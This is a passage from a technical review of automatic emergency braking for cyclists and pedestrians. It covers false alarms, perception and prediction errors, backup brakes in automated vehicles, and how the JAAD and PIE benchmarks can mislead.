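Warnings led drivers to stop, or reach their lowest speed, 13.9 to 15.0 metres from the pedestrian on average, compared with 11.7 metres without a warning. After early warnings, some drivers only slowed down until they could see whether the pedestrian would cross. Large and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have begun to ignore the system, but drivers have little reason to stop for somebody who stays on the pavement. The analysis of braking combined correct and false warnings, so it doesn't show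 whether a false alarm makes drivers slower to respond to the next real danger.

In ordinary driving, warnings would be much rarer than in the study, and a larger share would be false. The participants received about one warning a minute, with at most four false alarms for each correct warning. The invented system in the base-rate calculation produced 105 false alarms for each correct intervention, but a driver would experience a false alarm only every other day. Large and colleagues caution that drivers' views could change when interventions are rare.

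A few short drives also cannot show whether people eventually switch the system off. Mohammadi, like Rasch and Dozza, writes that repeated unnecessary interventions destroy trust and lead drivers to stop using a system. This is plausible, but none of them measured it, and Rasch and Dozza rely on papers from 2000 and 2003. Owners' complaints show that some drivers are annoyed, but not how many turn the system off. A more direct test would record the settings of many cars for months, along with every warning and every use of the brakes.

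Such recordings could also show what drivers thought of each intervention. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang search city bus data for automatic braking and classify each event by collision risk and the driver's response. For example, a driver who presses the accelerator while the system is braking presumably considers the braking unnecessary. The method needs no questionnaire, but it doesn't show what the passengers thought.

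Large and colleagues mention a proposal to remove the off switch and let drivers adjust the sensitivity and volume instead. Lower sensitivity would mean fewer false alarms and more missed interventions, but the driver would keep some protection. The proposal works only if drivers don't find another way to disable the system.

### Whose judgement counts

Cyclists, as well as drivers, can judge whether a warning was justified. Lin and colleagues asked 32 people to rate the same overtaking manoeuvres from the driver's and the cyclist's positions. Each participant watched 16 simulated passes from the seat of a stationary car and 16 from a stationary bicycle. The overtaking car travelled at 25 or 40 mph (40 or 64 km/h), with or without a bike lane and with or without oncoming traffic. It moved out by one of two distances taken from recordings of real drivers.

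When the car left less room, participants on the bicycle perceived a greater risk of collision. Their ratings rose by 0.16 points on the researchers' combined score with a bike lane and by 0.43 points in a shared lane. In the driver's seat, the increase was 0.01 points, which was not statistically significant. Because the same people gave both sets of ratings, the difference can't be due to cyclists being more cautious than drivers. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate the distance to the bicycle from the driver's seat.

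At the higher speed, a smaller gap lowered drivers' satisfaction by only 0.18 points, and at the lower speed they slightly preferred it. Oncoming traffic had a much larger effect. At the higher speed, its absence raised satisfaction by 1.15 points.

The study is a poor guide to how much room a car should leave. The two settings differed by only 21 to 31 centimetres, and the published distances do not match their labels. For a shared lane without oncoming traffic, the report lists 2.14 metres from the middle of the lane as the smaller movement and 1.83 metres as the bigger one. The ratings make sense if the labels are right, but the study still gives no reliable figure for the gap. Participants also watched the manoeuvres without ever being in danger.

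Suppose a system warns a driver who is about to pass a cyclist, leaving a gap that satisfies the driver but frightens the cyclist. The driver would call the warning a false alarm, while the cyclist would probably be grateful for it. If the car would have passed without touching the bicycle, an outcome-centred count would include the warning as a false alarm.

Drivers' opinions matter because drivers can switch the system off. They are the right measure of perceived false alarms, but a poor test of whether an intervention was required, because the driver may not have seen the cyclist and is not the one who would be hit. Cyclists' opinions don't measure danger precisely either. In Sapienza and Bazilinskyy's online experiment, reported in *Enhancing Cyclist Safety in the EU*, 200 participants consistently underestimated overtaking distances, especially wide ones, though they felt safer with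 more distance. It seems best to judge whether an intervention was required by the danger to the cyclist, and to use drivers' opinions to decide how and when to warn them.

An automated vehicle has no driver, so these experiments apply only to its passengers' comfort. Boda and colleagues suggest that people may accept automated driving more readily if it stays within a driver's comfort zone. But the ratings made from the cyclist's position indicate that a vehicle tuned only to its occupants' comfort would pass too close for many cyclists. The software can avoid this by planning a wider or slower pass.

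## How learned detectors and predictors feed the brakes

A pre-collision system processes sensor data in a chain of software steps, each relying on the one before. A detector finds the cyclist, a tracker estimates the cyclist's speed, a predictor forecasts the cyclist's movement, and a collision check compares that forecast with the car's own path. If the threat persists, the software brakes. A small error in an early step can cause a false alarm or a missed intervention.

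The crossing cyclist from the braking calculations is riding at 5.2 m/s towards the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Two seconds before the collision, the car is 27.8 metres from the crossing point, and the bicycle's front wheel is 10.4 metres to the side.

### From sensor data to a box

A camera shows what an object looks like and in which direction it lies, but software has to infer the distance, for instance from the object's height in the image:

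distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

In a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a rider 1.7 metres tall fills 92 pixels at 27.8 metres. If the software measures the rider as one pixel too tall, the estimated distance falls by 30 centimetres, whereas a sideways error of one pixel shifts the estimated position by less than 2 centimetres. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, and radar also measures how fast an object is approaching along the line between the sensor and the object. But only 1.8 m/s of this cyclist's speed is along that line, so the software must calculate the sideways speed mainly from successive positions.

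The detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples. For each object it outputs a box, a class such as "cyclist", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Designers choose the lowest confidence that counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold helps the system detect riders who are hard to see, but also causes more false detections.

Engineers check a box against the true one by how much the two overlap:

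intersection over union = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

*CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of roadside sensors that help cars detect pedestrians and cyclists, counts a detection as correct when the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes exceeds 0.5. That standard is loose for braking, because a box of the right size can be out of place by almost a third of its length and still pass. For a bicycle 1.8 metres long seen from the side, that is an error of nearly 60 centimetres.

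### From boxes to a speed

The tracker has to match boxes in the new frame to objects in the last one. Pan and colleagues' backup brake does this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance between old and new positions.

Speed is the change in position divided by the time between frames, so small position errors become large speed errors. If two positions 0.1 seconds apart each have a typical random error of 10 centimetres, the speed has a typical error of 1.4 m/s. Trackers reduce this with a Kalman filter, which combines a forecast with each new measurement:

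forecast position = last position + speed × time step

new position = forecast position + K × (measured position − forecast position)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the measurements are more reliable than the forecast. The filter corrects the speed in a similar way.

*Temporal Margins and Behavioral Features for Early Risk Assessment* (2025), a Japanese study of cyclists and turning cars, shows how small errors in position can lead to large errors in acceleration. Its cameras were fixed to traffic lights, and people marked the wheels by hand, so positions were uncertain by less than a millimetre. The resulting error was only 0.026 m/s in speed but 1.11 m/s² in acceleration, not far below the 1.5 m/s² at which Dozza and colleagues' volunteers braked comfortably. A Kalman filter cut the acceleration error to about 0.25 m/s². A moving car measures positions much less precisely, so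 it will struggle to measure the deceleration that shows a rider is stopping.

Smoothing also adds delay. Measuring speed over half a second instead of a tenth cuts the typical error in the example above from 1.4 to 0.28 m/s. But if the rider has been braking at 3 m/s² for that half second, the measured speed is 0.75 m/s above the rider's current speed.

### Three kinds of predictor

The simplest predictor assumes constant velocity:

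future position = present position + speed × time

For the cyclist in the example, it predicts that the front wheel will be in the middle of the car's path after two seconds. It needs no training and is hard to outperform over a few tenths of a second, but it cannot represent a rider who is about to stop.

A learned path predictor is a network trained on recorded traffic. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the usual inputs: the past positions, speeds, headings and types of all road users, together with the map and the traffic lights. The output is a set of possible paths, each with a probability. The software then adds up the dangerous ones:

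probability of a collision = sum of the probabilities of all paths that meet the car

Suppose the network gives a 50 per cent probability that the cyclist will cross, 40 per cent that they will wait, and 10 per cent that they will turn away, so the probability of a collision is 50 per cent. A network that produced only one path, trained to minimize its average squared error, could miss this danger. If half of such riders cross into the middle of the car's path and half stop 2.5 metres short of the middle, their average position is 1.25 metres from the middle, outside the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. The network would predict a safe position that no rider takes.

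A classifier gives only a probability that the person will cross. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, notes that researchers usually treat intention as a choice between categories and a path as a set of numbers to estimate. The classifier's answer has to be combined with timing, because someone who crosses behind the car is in no danger:

probability of a collision = probability of crossing × probability of being hit if they cross

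| Predictor | Output for the cyclist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Front wheel in the middle of the path in 2 seconds | Cannot forecast a stop or a turn |
| Learned paths | Cross 50%, wait 40%, turn away 10% | Depends on similar riders in the training data |
| Classifier | Will cross, 60% | Does not give the time or place of crossing |

Luo and colleagues, several of whom work at Waymo, combined the last two. They showed camera images to a large language model and asked what each pedestrian would do in the next three seconds, such as cross, turn or wait. Their system converts the answer into numbers and adds it to what the path predictor already has:

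new features = old features + gain × answer

The network learns a gain between −1 and 1, so it can largely ignore an unhelpful answer. The method has separate questions for vehicles and pedestrians but none for cyclists, although the pedestrian questions cover whether the person is using a bicycle, scooter or similar vehicle. The method also leaves out images of people who are hidden or too far away, so the language model cannot help with many of the people whose intentions are hardest to read.

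A predicted probability helps the system decide when to brake only if it is accurate. Of all riders given a 20 per cent chance of crossing, about one in five should cross. The robotaxi company Zoox recalled software that failed in this way with cars edging out of driveways. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a Zoox vehicle travelling at more than 40 mph (64 km/h) could make "an inaccurately confident prediction" and be unable to avoid a collision.

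The training data can add to this overconfidence. According to the survey of driving datasets, the most widely used forecasting datasets mainly supply finished tracks instead of raw sensor data. A network trained on clean tracks may make overconfident predictions from noisy ones.

### How small errors grow

An error in speed becomes an error in position that grows with time:

position error = speed error × time

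If the tracker underestimates the crossing cyclist's speed by 0.5 m/s, the predicted position after two seconds is 1 metre too far back. The software then places the front wheel 10 centimetres short of the car's path and predicts no collision. Overestimating the speed by the same amount does no harm here, because the software places the front wheel 1 metre past the middle of the path, with the rest of the bicycle still in front of the car.

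For a cyclist riding ahead in the same direction, the same error can cause a false alarm. Suppose there are 70 centimetres between the handlebar and the side of the car's path, and the tracker wrongly reports that the bicycle is drifting inwards at 0.5 m/s. If the software predicts two seconds ahead, it expects an overlap of 30 centimetres, but if it predicts only one second ahead, the error is 50 centimetres and the bicycle stays clear. Waiting therefore removes some false alarms even if the tracker gets no better, as long as the braking deadline has not passed.

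An error in acceleration causes an error in predicted position that grows with the square of the time. An acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² moves the predicted position by 25 centimetres after one second and 1 metre after two. A predictor that uses acceleration can detect braking earlier, but it is more sensitive to noise.

### Checking for a collision and confirming it

Pan and colleagues' collision check first works out when the front of the car will reach the object, then where the object will be at that moment. Leaving out a small safety margin, it predicts a collision if:

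|d + u × t| ≤ (width of the car's path + width of the object) ÷ 2

Here d is the distance from the middle of the path to the centre of the object, u is the object's sideways speed, and t is the time until the car arrives. The object's width is measured across the car's path, so for a crossing bicycle it is the bicycle's full length, 1.8 metres. The bicycle's centre is 11.3 metres from the middle of the path and moving towards it at 5.2 m/s, so after two seconds it will be 0.9 metres from the middle. This is within the limit of 1.8 metres, so the software predicts a collision.

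The system also has to judge how urgent the threat is. One measure compares the braking the car needs with the braking it has:

urgency = required deceleration ÷ available deceleration

With a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, the car must decelerate at 3.9 m/s² to stop before the crossing point. If it can brake at 8 m/s², the urgency is 0.48. The urgency reaches 1 at the braking deadline.

Most systems brake only if the threat persists, for more than 0.3 seconds in Betschinske and Peters' simple AEB and for three consecutive frames in *CarlaNCAP*. This requirement filters out most false detections that occur independently from frame to frame. If one had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any frame, it would appear in three consecutive frames only once in 8,000 tries. But errors in real frames are not independent, and a reflection or a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van can cause a false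 detection that lasts several seconds, too long for a short wait to filter out.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds. This delay does no harm if the software confirms the threat before the last moment when braking can prevent a collision. But if the cyclist first appears as a threat at that moment, the car starts braking 4.2 metres too late and hits them at about 29 km/h.

A rule that requires detection in consecutive frames is especially slow to confirm riders whom the detector finds only intermittently. If the detector has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding a rider in each frame, it has only a 51 per cent chance of finding the rider in all three of any three given frames, and each miss restarts the count. Pan and colleagues therefore let their system brake without confirmation when a newly detected object is very close and blocks enough of the car's path.

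### Riders who are hard to classify or track

A person pushing a bicycle resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and the class the detector assigns affects the forecast. In Betschinske and Peters' simulation, the box representing the road user is at least 60 centimetres long for a pedestrian and 1.5 metres for a bicycle. If a 60-centimetre box is centred on the person, the bicycle sticks out by 45 centimetres at each end. At 5 km/h, the bicycle then enters the car's path a third of a second earlier than predicted and leaves it a third of a second later.

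Choosing "cyclist" can be worse. Suppose the person will be in front of the car in 2.5 seconds, but the predictor uses the acceleration of a rider setting off, about 1.2 m/s². The predicted position of the bicycle is then 3.8 metres further on, safely past the car.

A cyclist seen head-on also looks like a pedestrian, because the wheels line up and the bicycle is barely visible. Speed is hard to judge from the camera image too. At 30 metres, an approaching cyclist's image grows only about one pixel more in a tenth of a second than an approaching walker's. Radar measures this speed well, since nearly all the movement is along the line to the car, but it cannot show that the rider is about to turn across the road. *Bicyclist Recognition and Orientation Estimation from On-board Vision System* (Gu and Kamijo, 2015) presents a method that separates cyclists from pedestrians and then estimates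 which way the rider's head and body are facing. *Cyclist collision avoidance using imagery sensor* (Aderum, Felsberg and colleagues, 2019) still describes turning cyclists as particularly difficult to predict.

When a parked van partly hides a rider, the detector's bounding box covers only the visible part. If the rider emerges front wheel first, the front edge of the box moves at the rider's speed while the back edge stays at the corner of the van, so the centre moves at half the rider's speed. For a rider travelling at 5.2 m/s, a tracker that follows the centre measures 2.6 m/s until the whole bicycle is visible, about a third of a second later. In a prediction one second ahead, that error puts the bicycle 2.6 metres too far back. Following the front edge avoids the problem, as long as the software detects that something is hiding the rest of the bicycle.

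Sometimes the class changes from frame to frame. If the software starts a new track each time, it loses the movement history and has to estimate the speed again, as happened in 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle. A safer tracker matches objects by position and keeps a probability for each class:

probability of a collision = sum over classes of (probability of the class × probability of a collision for that class)

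Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the object is a cyclist and a 40 per cent chance that it is a pedestrian, and the probability of a collision is 50 per cent for a cyclist and 20 per cent for a pedestrian. Weighted by these chances, the combined collision probability is a steady 38 per cent. If the software used only the latest class, its estimate would jump between 50 and 20 per cent and might never stay above a 30 per cent threshold for three consecutive frames.

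Losing track of a person is dangerous even when the vehicle is stationary. According to an NHTSA recall notice (2025), a Zoox vehicle that had stopped, or was moving at less than 0.5 m/s, could drive off without continuing to detect a person lying next to it.

### Slowing early and gently

The main way to handle an uncertain forecast is to match the response to the probability of a collision. For example, a car might keep its speed when that probability is below 5 per cent, slow at 2 m/s² between 5 and 50 per cent, and brake at 8 m/s² above 50 per cent.

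Gentle braking can prevent a collision by changing who arrives first. If the car in the example begins to slow at 2 m/s² three seconds before the collision, again with a delay of 0.2 seconds, it reaches the crossing point 1.1 seconds later. By then the bicycle has been clear of its path for more than half a second. If the cyclist turns out to be stopping and the car releases its brakes after one second, it has lost 7 km/h. If it then speeds up again at 1 m/s², the whole manoeuvre delays it by about a fifth of a second.

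Recorded traffic suggests that small adjustments could often prevent a collision. In half of the 36 braking events in which Betschinske and Peters' system had correctly predicted a collision, accelerating less or braking harder by well under 1 m/s² would have prevented it.

*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, by Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025), tested two-stage braking in simulations of real German crashes. A radio message from an approaching vehicle triggered partial braking, and the car's own sensors could then trigger AEB. This combination prevented many more crashes than the sensors alone. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) found that radio-triggered braking at a TTC of 2 seconds avoided every simulated crash, while braking at 1.5 seconds avoided about 99 per cent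 with less risk of a false alarm. Both studies concern hidden vehicles that transmit their position, which most bicycles don't. False alarms are the main drawback of braking early, but the second study leaves their frequency and consequences to future work.

That drawback depends on how many harmless encounters pass the lower threshold. If one in ten did, a car with 50 encounters a day would slow unnecessarily about five times a day. For an automated vehicle, the lost time would be about a second, but a driver who can see that the cyclist is waiting would perceive five false alarms a day. A cyclist may also take the slowing as an invitation to cross. Braking hard for a harmless cyclist, however, can cause a crash. Zoox reported that one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it in Las Vegas in April 2024, and a motorcycle hit it from behind.

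A high threshold for hard braking makes sense only while the car can still brake hard later and avoid a collision. If there is a 20 per cent chance of hitting someone at the last moment when hard braking could prevent it, continuing to slow gently means accepting that risk. The threshold should therefore fall as that moment approaches, to a level that balances the harm of a missed intervention against that of a false alarm.

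### The emergency brake beneath the planner

In an automated vehicle, the planner usually carries out this gentle slowing. It uses the predictions for everyone nearby to choose the vehicle's path and speed. A separate emergency brake intervenes only if that plan is about to cause a collision.

Waymo (2019) described using speed, trajectory and road context to predict other road users' movements. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, that helps with rare scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what others will do and generates the vehicle's own path. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the same arrangement. Producing the predictions and path together could help the software account for how a cyclist will respond when the vehicle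 slows, although Waymo gives no figures for this. A separate onboard layer checks the path before the vehicle follows it.

Zoox separates the layers further. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's own text reprinted by CleanTechnica, describes a collision check with its own perception and algorithms. The Next Web (2026) reports that this check can veto the main system's planned path. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the check works from raw sensor data, combines geometric rules with deep learning, and looks for obstacles along the intended path. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* instead describes a layer within motion planning that blocks unacceptable actions and can work with any driving software.

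A backup brake helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose the planner misses one dangerous cyclist in 1,000, and the backup misses 24 per cent of those it should catch, as Pan and colleagues' did in simulated crossings. If the errors are independent, the two together miss about one in 4,000. If both fail to see riders half hidden by vans, the backup adds little for those riders. A backup that gets its list of objects from the main system cannot brake for a cyclist missing from that list.

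Pan and colleagues' brake has its own lidar and takes only the planned path from the main system. It monitors the area the vehicle's body will sweep through, and the shape of that area matters on bends. In simulations with an obstacle at the outer edge of the path, the brake detected the obstacle every time when it used a simpler four-sided area, but often too late, and 36 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The brake prevented every collision when the area followed all four corners of the vehicle.

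This design avoids most false alarms for cyclists who stop at the kerb, because they never enter the monitored area. But it can't react to anyone until they enter it. In 73 per cent of the simulated crossings that would have ended in a collision, braking as soon as the target entered the area would have been too late to prevent it. Pan and colleagues left these cases out when they calculated that the system braked in 76 per cent of avoidable collisions. That figure counts brake commands, whether or not the vehicle then stopped in time. On average, the command came only 0.35 seconds before the impact would have occurred. The simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond and then gained force gradually, so with 0.35 seconds' notice a vehicle could stop short of the target only at speeds up to about 3 or 4 km/h.

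Widening the monitored area would give the backup brake more time, but the area would then include cyclists waiting at the kerb. To avoid braking for all of them, the backup would need to predict which ones will cross, and it could make the same mistakes about intention as the planner.

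## Tests on recorded and simulated traffic

Researchers test intention predictors and automatic emergency braking on recorded and simulated traffic because nobody can get hurt and every version of the software can be tested on the same encounters. In a prediction test, the software processes a short clip and predicts whether the person in it will cross. In a braking test, it decides when to brake, and the researchers determine whether it needed to brake each time.

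### JAAD and PIE

Most prediction tests use two collections of dashboard video. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 clips from North America and Europe, each 5 to 10 seconds long. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has more than six hours of driving in Toronto and 1,842 pedestrians. The head-turn figures given earlier come from PIE. PIE includes the car's measured speed, whereas JAAD has only a label such as "decelerating" or "moving fast".

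The usual task follows a benchmark that Iuliia Kotseruba and colleagues published in 2021. The software is given 16 frames, about half a second of video, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. Vinkestijn and You found 40 papers on this kind of prediction, but only 14 tested it more than two seconds ahead, and seven reached four seconds.

A crossing in these tests may be harmless. Someone who walks in front of a car waiting at a red light counts as a crosser, as does someone who crosses far ahead of a moving car. The prediction horizon ends when the person crosses, which may be well before the car arrives.

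The smaller version of JAAD contains 686 pedestrians with behaviour labels, of whom 495 crossed. The full version adds 2,100 people who were visible but did not intend to cross.

### Why accuracy misleads

*Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (Li and Müller, 2025) describes a neural network that combines seven inputs, including the pedestrian's pose and the car's speed. On the full JAAD set, its accuracy was 89 per cent, meaning that 89 per cent of all its predictions were right. Its precision was 70 per cent, so three in ten of the pedestrians it predicted would cross did not. Its recall was 63 per cent, so it missed more than a third of those who did cross.

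These percentages fit together only if about 17 per cent of the test cases were crossings. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be roughly:

| | Network predicts a crossing | Network predicts no crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Person crossed | 108 | 64 |
| Person did not cross | 46 | 782 |

A program that always predicted "will not cross" would be right in 828 of the 1,000 cases, or 83 per cent, but would miss everyone who crossed. The network's accuracy of 89 per cent is only six percentage points higher.

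The full set also contains many easy cases. On the smaller set, where the pedestrians either crossed or looked as if they might, the network's accuracy was 70 per cent. A simplified version of the network that predicted a crossing every time scored 63 per cent. The full network correctly identified 93 per cent of the pedestrians who crossed, but it also predicted a crossing for about two-thirds of those who did not, compared with about 6 per cent on the full set. The result on the smaller set is more relevant to a car approaching someone at a kerb.

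Newer models do better. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 91 per cent accuracy, 74 per cent precision and 78 per cent recall on the full JAAD set, and 84 per cent precision and 81 per cent recall on PIE. This means that about one in four pedestrians the model predicted would cross on JAAD, and one in six on PIE, did not cross.

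Ranking models by accuracy can favour the wrong one. Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, compare 16 models, including their own. PedFormer had the highest accuracy on the full JAAD set, 93 per cent, but identified only 46 per cent of the crossers. Their model had an accuracy of 89 per cent and identified 82 per cent. PedFormer's figures are consistent only if about 9 per cent of its test cases were crossings, half the usual share, so it may not have been tested on the same cases as the others. SF-GRU, an older model, has an accuracy of 84 per cent in this comparison but 76 per cent in Li and Müller's. A gap of one or two points between models from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

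The number of test cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rahman and colleagues start a new clip every three frames, so a pedestrian who stays in view can appear in about ten nearly identical cases. One person who hesitates at the kerb may count as ten errors or ten successes.

Precision would also be lower on the road, where a smaller share of pedestrians cross. If Li and Müller's network made errors at the same rates on a street where one pedestrian in 50 crosses, its precision would drop from 70 to 19 per cent.

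### Predicting up to four seconds ahead

Vinkestijn and You tested models at one, two, three and four seconds, and combined two kinds of predictor in their own. A motion model called TrEP uses the pedestrian's position in the picture and the car's speed. A vision-language model looks at eight frames with a red box around the pedestrian, reads a list of cues to check, and answers yes or no. The researchers convert its answer into a score by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two words:

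language score = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

combined score = β × motion score + (1 − β) × language score

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. The software predicts a crossing when the combined score passes a threshold.

They compare the models mainly by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

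They also report AUC, the chance that a model gives a random crosser a higher score than a random non-crosser. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. All the models below learned from PIE alone:

| Prediction horizon | Combined model on PIE, F1 | Combined model on PIE, AUC | Combined model on JAAD, AUC | Motion model alone on JAAD, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 2 seconds | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
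| 3 seconds | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 seconds | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The F1 of 0.66 was the best of any model tested on PIE at four seconds under the same conditions. Predicting that everyone will cross would give 0.43, since 27 per cent of the cases were crossings. Together with an accuracy of 81 per cent, the F1 implies a recall of about 68 per cent and a precision of about 64 per cent, so more than a third of the people predicted to cross would not. An automated vehicle could slow slightly in response to such a forecast, but the forecast is far too unreliable to trigger hard braking.

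Even these results are somewhat optimistic. Vinkestijn and You chose each model's threshold and the weight β on one half of the test cases and scored the models on the other half, repeating this with 20 different splits. A car on a new street has no labelled pedestrians from that street for tuning its threshold. The training and test recordings also came from the same city.

Most of the models failed when moved from PIE to JAAD. At three and four seconds, the models from earlier papers had AUCs between 0.27 and 0.56, and most were no better than guessing. The vision-language model on its own had the highest AUC at four seconds, 0.63. But JAAD had only 59 cases at that horizon, about 20 of them crossings, so the margin of error is roughly 0.15 either way and chance could explain the whole advantage. No model had an F1 above 0.51, the score from predicting that everyone will cross.

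JAAD has no measured speed, so Vinkestijn and You estimated it from the video. They doubt that the estimates caused the failure, because the motion model scored the same on PIE with estimated and measured speeds. It seems more likely that the models had learned patterns in Toronto's streets and traffic that do not hold elsewhere.

Landry and Akhloufi tried to remedy this by training each model on both PIE and JAAD. They left out the car's speed because JAAD does not measure it. Their own model's F1 on PIE was 0.77, down from 0.87 when it was trained on PIE alone with speed included. On JAAD, its F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.65. An older model predicted that everyone in JAAD would cross. Training on a second collection therefore does not guarantee that a model will work on both.

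Computing time is another constraint. On a consumer graphics card, Landry and Akhloufi's model takes about 0.2 seconds to prepare its inputs and make a prediction, not counting the time needed to detect and track the pedestrian. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time. This delay matters little four seconds ahead, but it matters more close to the braking deadline, because it is as long as the brake delay assumed earlier.

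### Vision-language models without special training

General-purpose vision-language models can attempt to predict whether a pedestrian will cross without being trained on crossings. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Seeing Beyond Frames*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro short clips from the smaller JAAD set and asked whether the marked pedestrian would be crossing one second later. With the speed label added to the video, Gemini had a precision of 96 per cent and a recall of 69 per cent. The trained models they compared it with had precisions of 61 to 77 per cent.

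The model's high precision, which suggests few false alarms, partly reflects the choice of test cases. Its accuracy was 73 per cent, which is consistent with the other figures only if about 80 per cent of the cases were crossings. A program that answered "crossing" every time, without using the video, would then have had a precision and an accuracy of about 80 per cent, making it more accurate than the model. In Li and Müller's test on the smaller set, only about 63 per cent of the cases were crossings, so the two precisions are not comparable.

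The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, used software to generate and score variations of a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4V. A prompt that only assigned the model its role and task was 54 per cent accurate. Asking it to observe posture, limbs and body orientation raised accuracy to 62 per cent, and describing how the car's speed had changed raised it to 72 per cent. The researchers chose the best prompts using the same 365 cases on which they compared them, so the gains would probably be smaller on new cases.

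### What the car's speed may give away

The car's speed is among the most useful inputs in these tests, although it doesn't directly describe the pedestrian. When Vinkestijn and You removed it from their vision-language model's prompt, the F1 at four seconds fell from 0.55 to 0.38. With speed as the only cue in the prompt, the F1 was 0.56, slightly better than with all seven cues. With images and no cues, it was only 0.31.

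A human was driving in all these recordings. A driver who expects a pedestrian to cross will often slow down, so the software can learn that a slowing car means a crossing pedestrian and end up repeating the driver's guess. The change in speed seems to matter more than the speed itself. In Azarmi and colleagues' test, giving the model the speed as a number improved accuracy by only two points, while describing the change over time improved it by ten. Some of their best prompts included the fact that the car was decelerating. Adding JAAD's speed label, which describes what the driver was doing, raised Gemini's accuracy from 64 to 73 per cent.

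The car's speed could help predict crossings without revealing the driver's own guess about the pedestrian, for two reasons. A slowing car may encourage people to cross, as the cyclist experiments suggested. Cars also slow down for red lights and busy junctions, where pedestrians cross anyway. Vinkestijn and You's results give some support to the second explanation. Adding only the speed to the prompt raised F1 by 0.25 or 0.26 at every horizon from one to four seconds. If the speed mainly revealed the driver's reaction to one pedestrian, the gain should be larger closer to the crossing. But an experienced driver may also anticipate a crossing four seconds ahead, so these results cannot rule out that the speed reveals the driver's guess.

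The explanation matters a great deal for driver assistance. If a driver is reading a text message and keeps driving at 50 km/h towards someone about to step out, a model that has learned to predict crossings from the driver's slowing would predict that nobody will cross. It would miss the danger when the driver needs help, yet predict crossings that attentive drivers were already reacting to.

When Landry and Akhloufi removed the car's speed from their model's inputs, its recall on PIE fell from 88 to 76 per cent, while precision stayed almost the same at 87 per cent. The model missed twice as many pedestrians who crossed, but the share of its alarms that were false barely changed. If the speed helps because drivers have already reacted, the recall of 88 per cent is too optimistic for inattentive drivers.

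In an automated vehicle, the software controls the speed, so the same reliance on vehicle speed could create a loop. The vehicle slows as a precaution, the predictor treats the slowing as evidence of a crossing, and the vehicle slows further for somebody who is only waiting. A fairer test for both uses would separately score the cases in which the recorded driver kept a steady speed, to show how well the software can predict crossings from the pedestrian and the street alone.

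### The few tests on cyclists

JAAD and PIE label pedestrians, so none of these results shows how well software predicts a cyclist's crossing. Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and Tran (2025), in *VRU-CIPI*, note that most available datasets leave out cyclists and e-scooter riders. Their own dataset includes both, along with people in electric wheelchairs. They recorded 270 hours of video with eight fixed cameras at two large junctions in Florida, by day and night and in rain, and found 962 people to study.

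A corner of a junction often serves two crossings, and their model correctly predicted which one a person would take in 96.45 per cent of cases. It uses the person's speed, direction, and body and face angles over 2.5 seconds, about five times the observation period of the models tested on JAAD and PIE. The researchers want to use it to switch on the right pedestrian signal and to warn connected cars by radio. A person who has already entered a waiting area at a junction is likely to cross somewhere, so the accuracy does not show how well a car could tell a rider who will wait from one who will not.

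A fixed camera also has an easier view than one in a moving car, because it can record the same corner for hours and the researchers can mark the waiting areas in advance. The Gothenburg model relied on a roadside sensor. Neither test used a sensor in the approaching car, where a pre-collision system has to make its prediction.

Tests on pedestrians are a doubtful substitute for tests on cyclists. A cyclist has a different pose, moves several times faster and can coast towards a kerb without any sign of stopping. A car that applied a pedestrian predictor to cyclists would rely on patterns nobody had tested on them.

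### Replaying an emergency brake on drone recordings

To measure how often a car would brake, which prediction scores do not show, Betschinske and Peters ran their simple AEB on traffic filmed from above by drones. The recordings give the position and speed of every road user 25 times a second. They treated each recorded car in turn as if it had the system and noted when the system would have braked, leaving the recorded traffic unchanged.

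The researchers judged each braking event with the reconstruction described earlier, which compares the predicted collision with what would have happened if the driver had not reacted. They counted the prediction as false if the outlines of the car and the other road user stayed apart, even by a few centimetres. They also counted it as false if the outlines touched in the original recording, because they suspected a measurement error.

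The software would have braked 358 times. In 108 of these events, one of the road users left the recording before the predicted collision, usually because the drone could see no further, so the researchers had no complete outcome to check. The other 250 depended strongly on the type of road:

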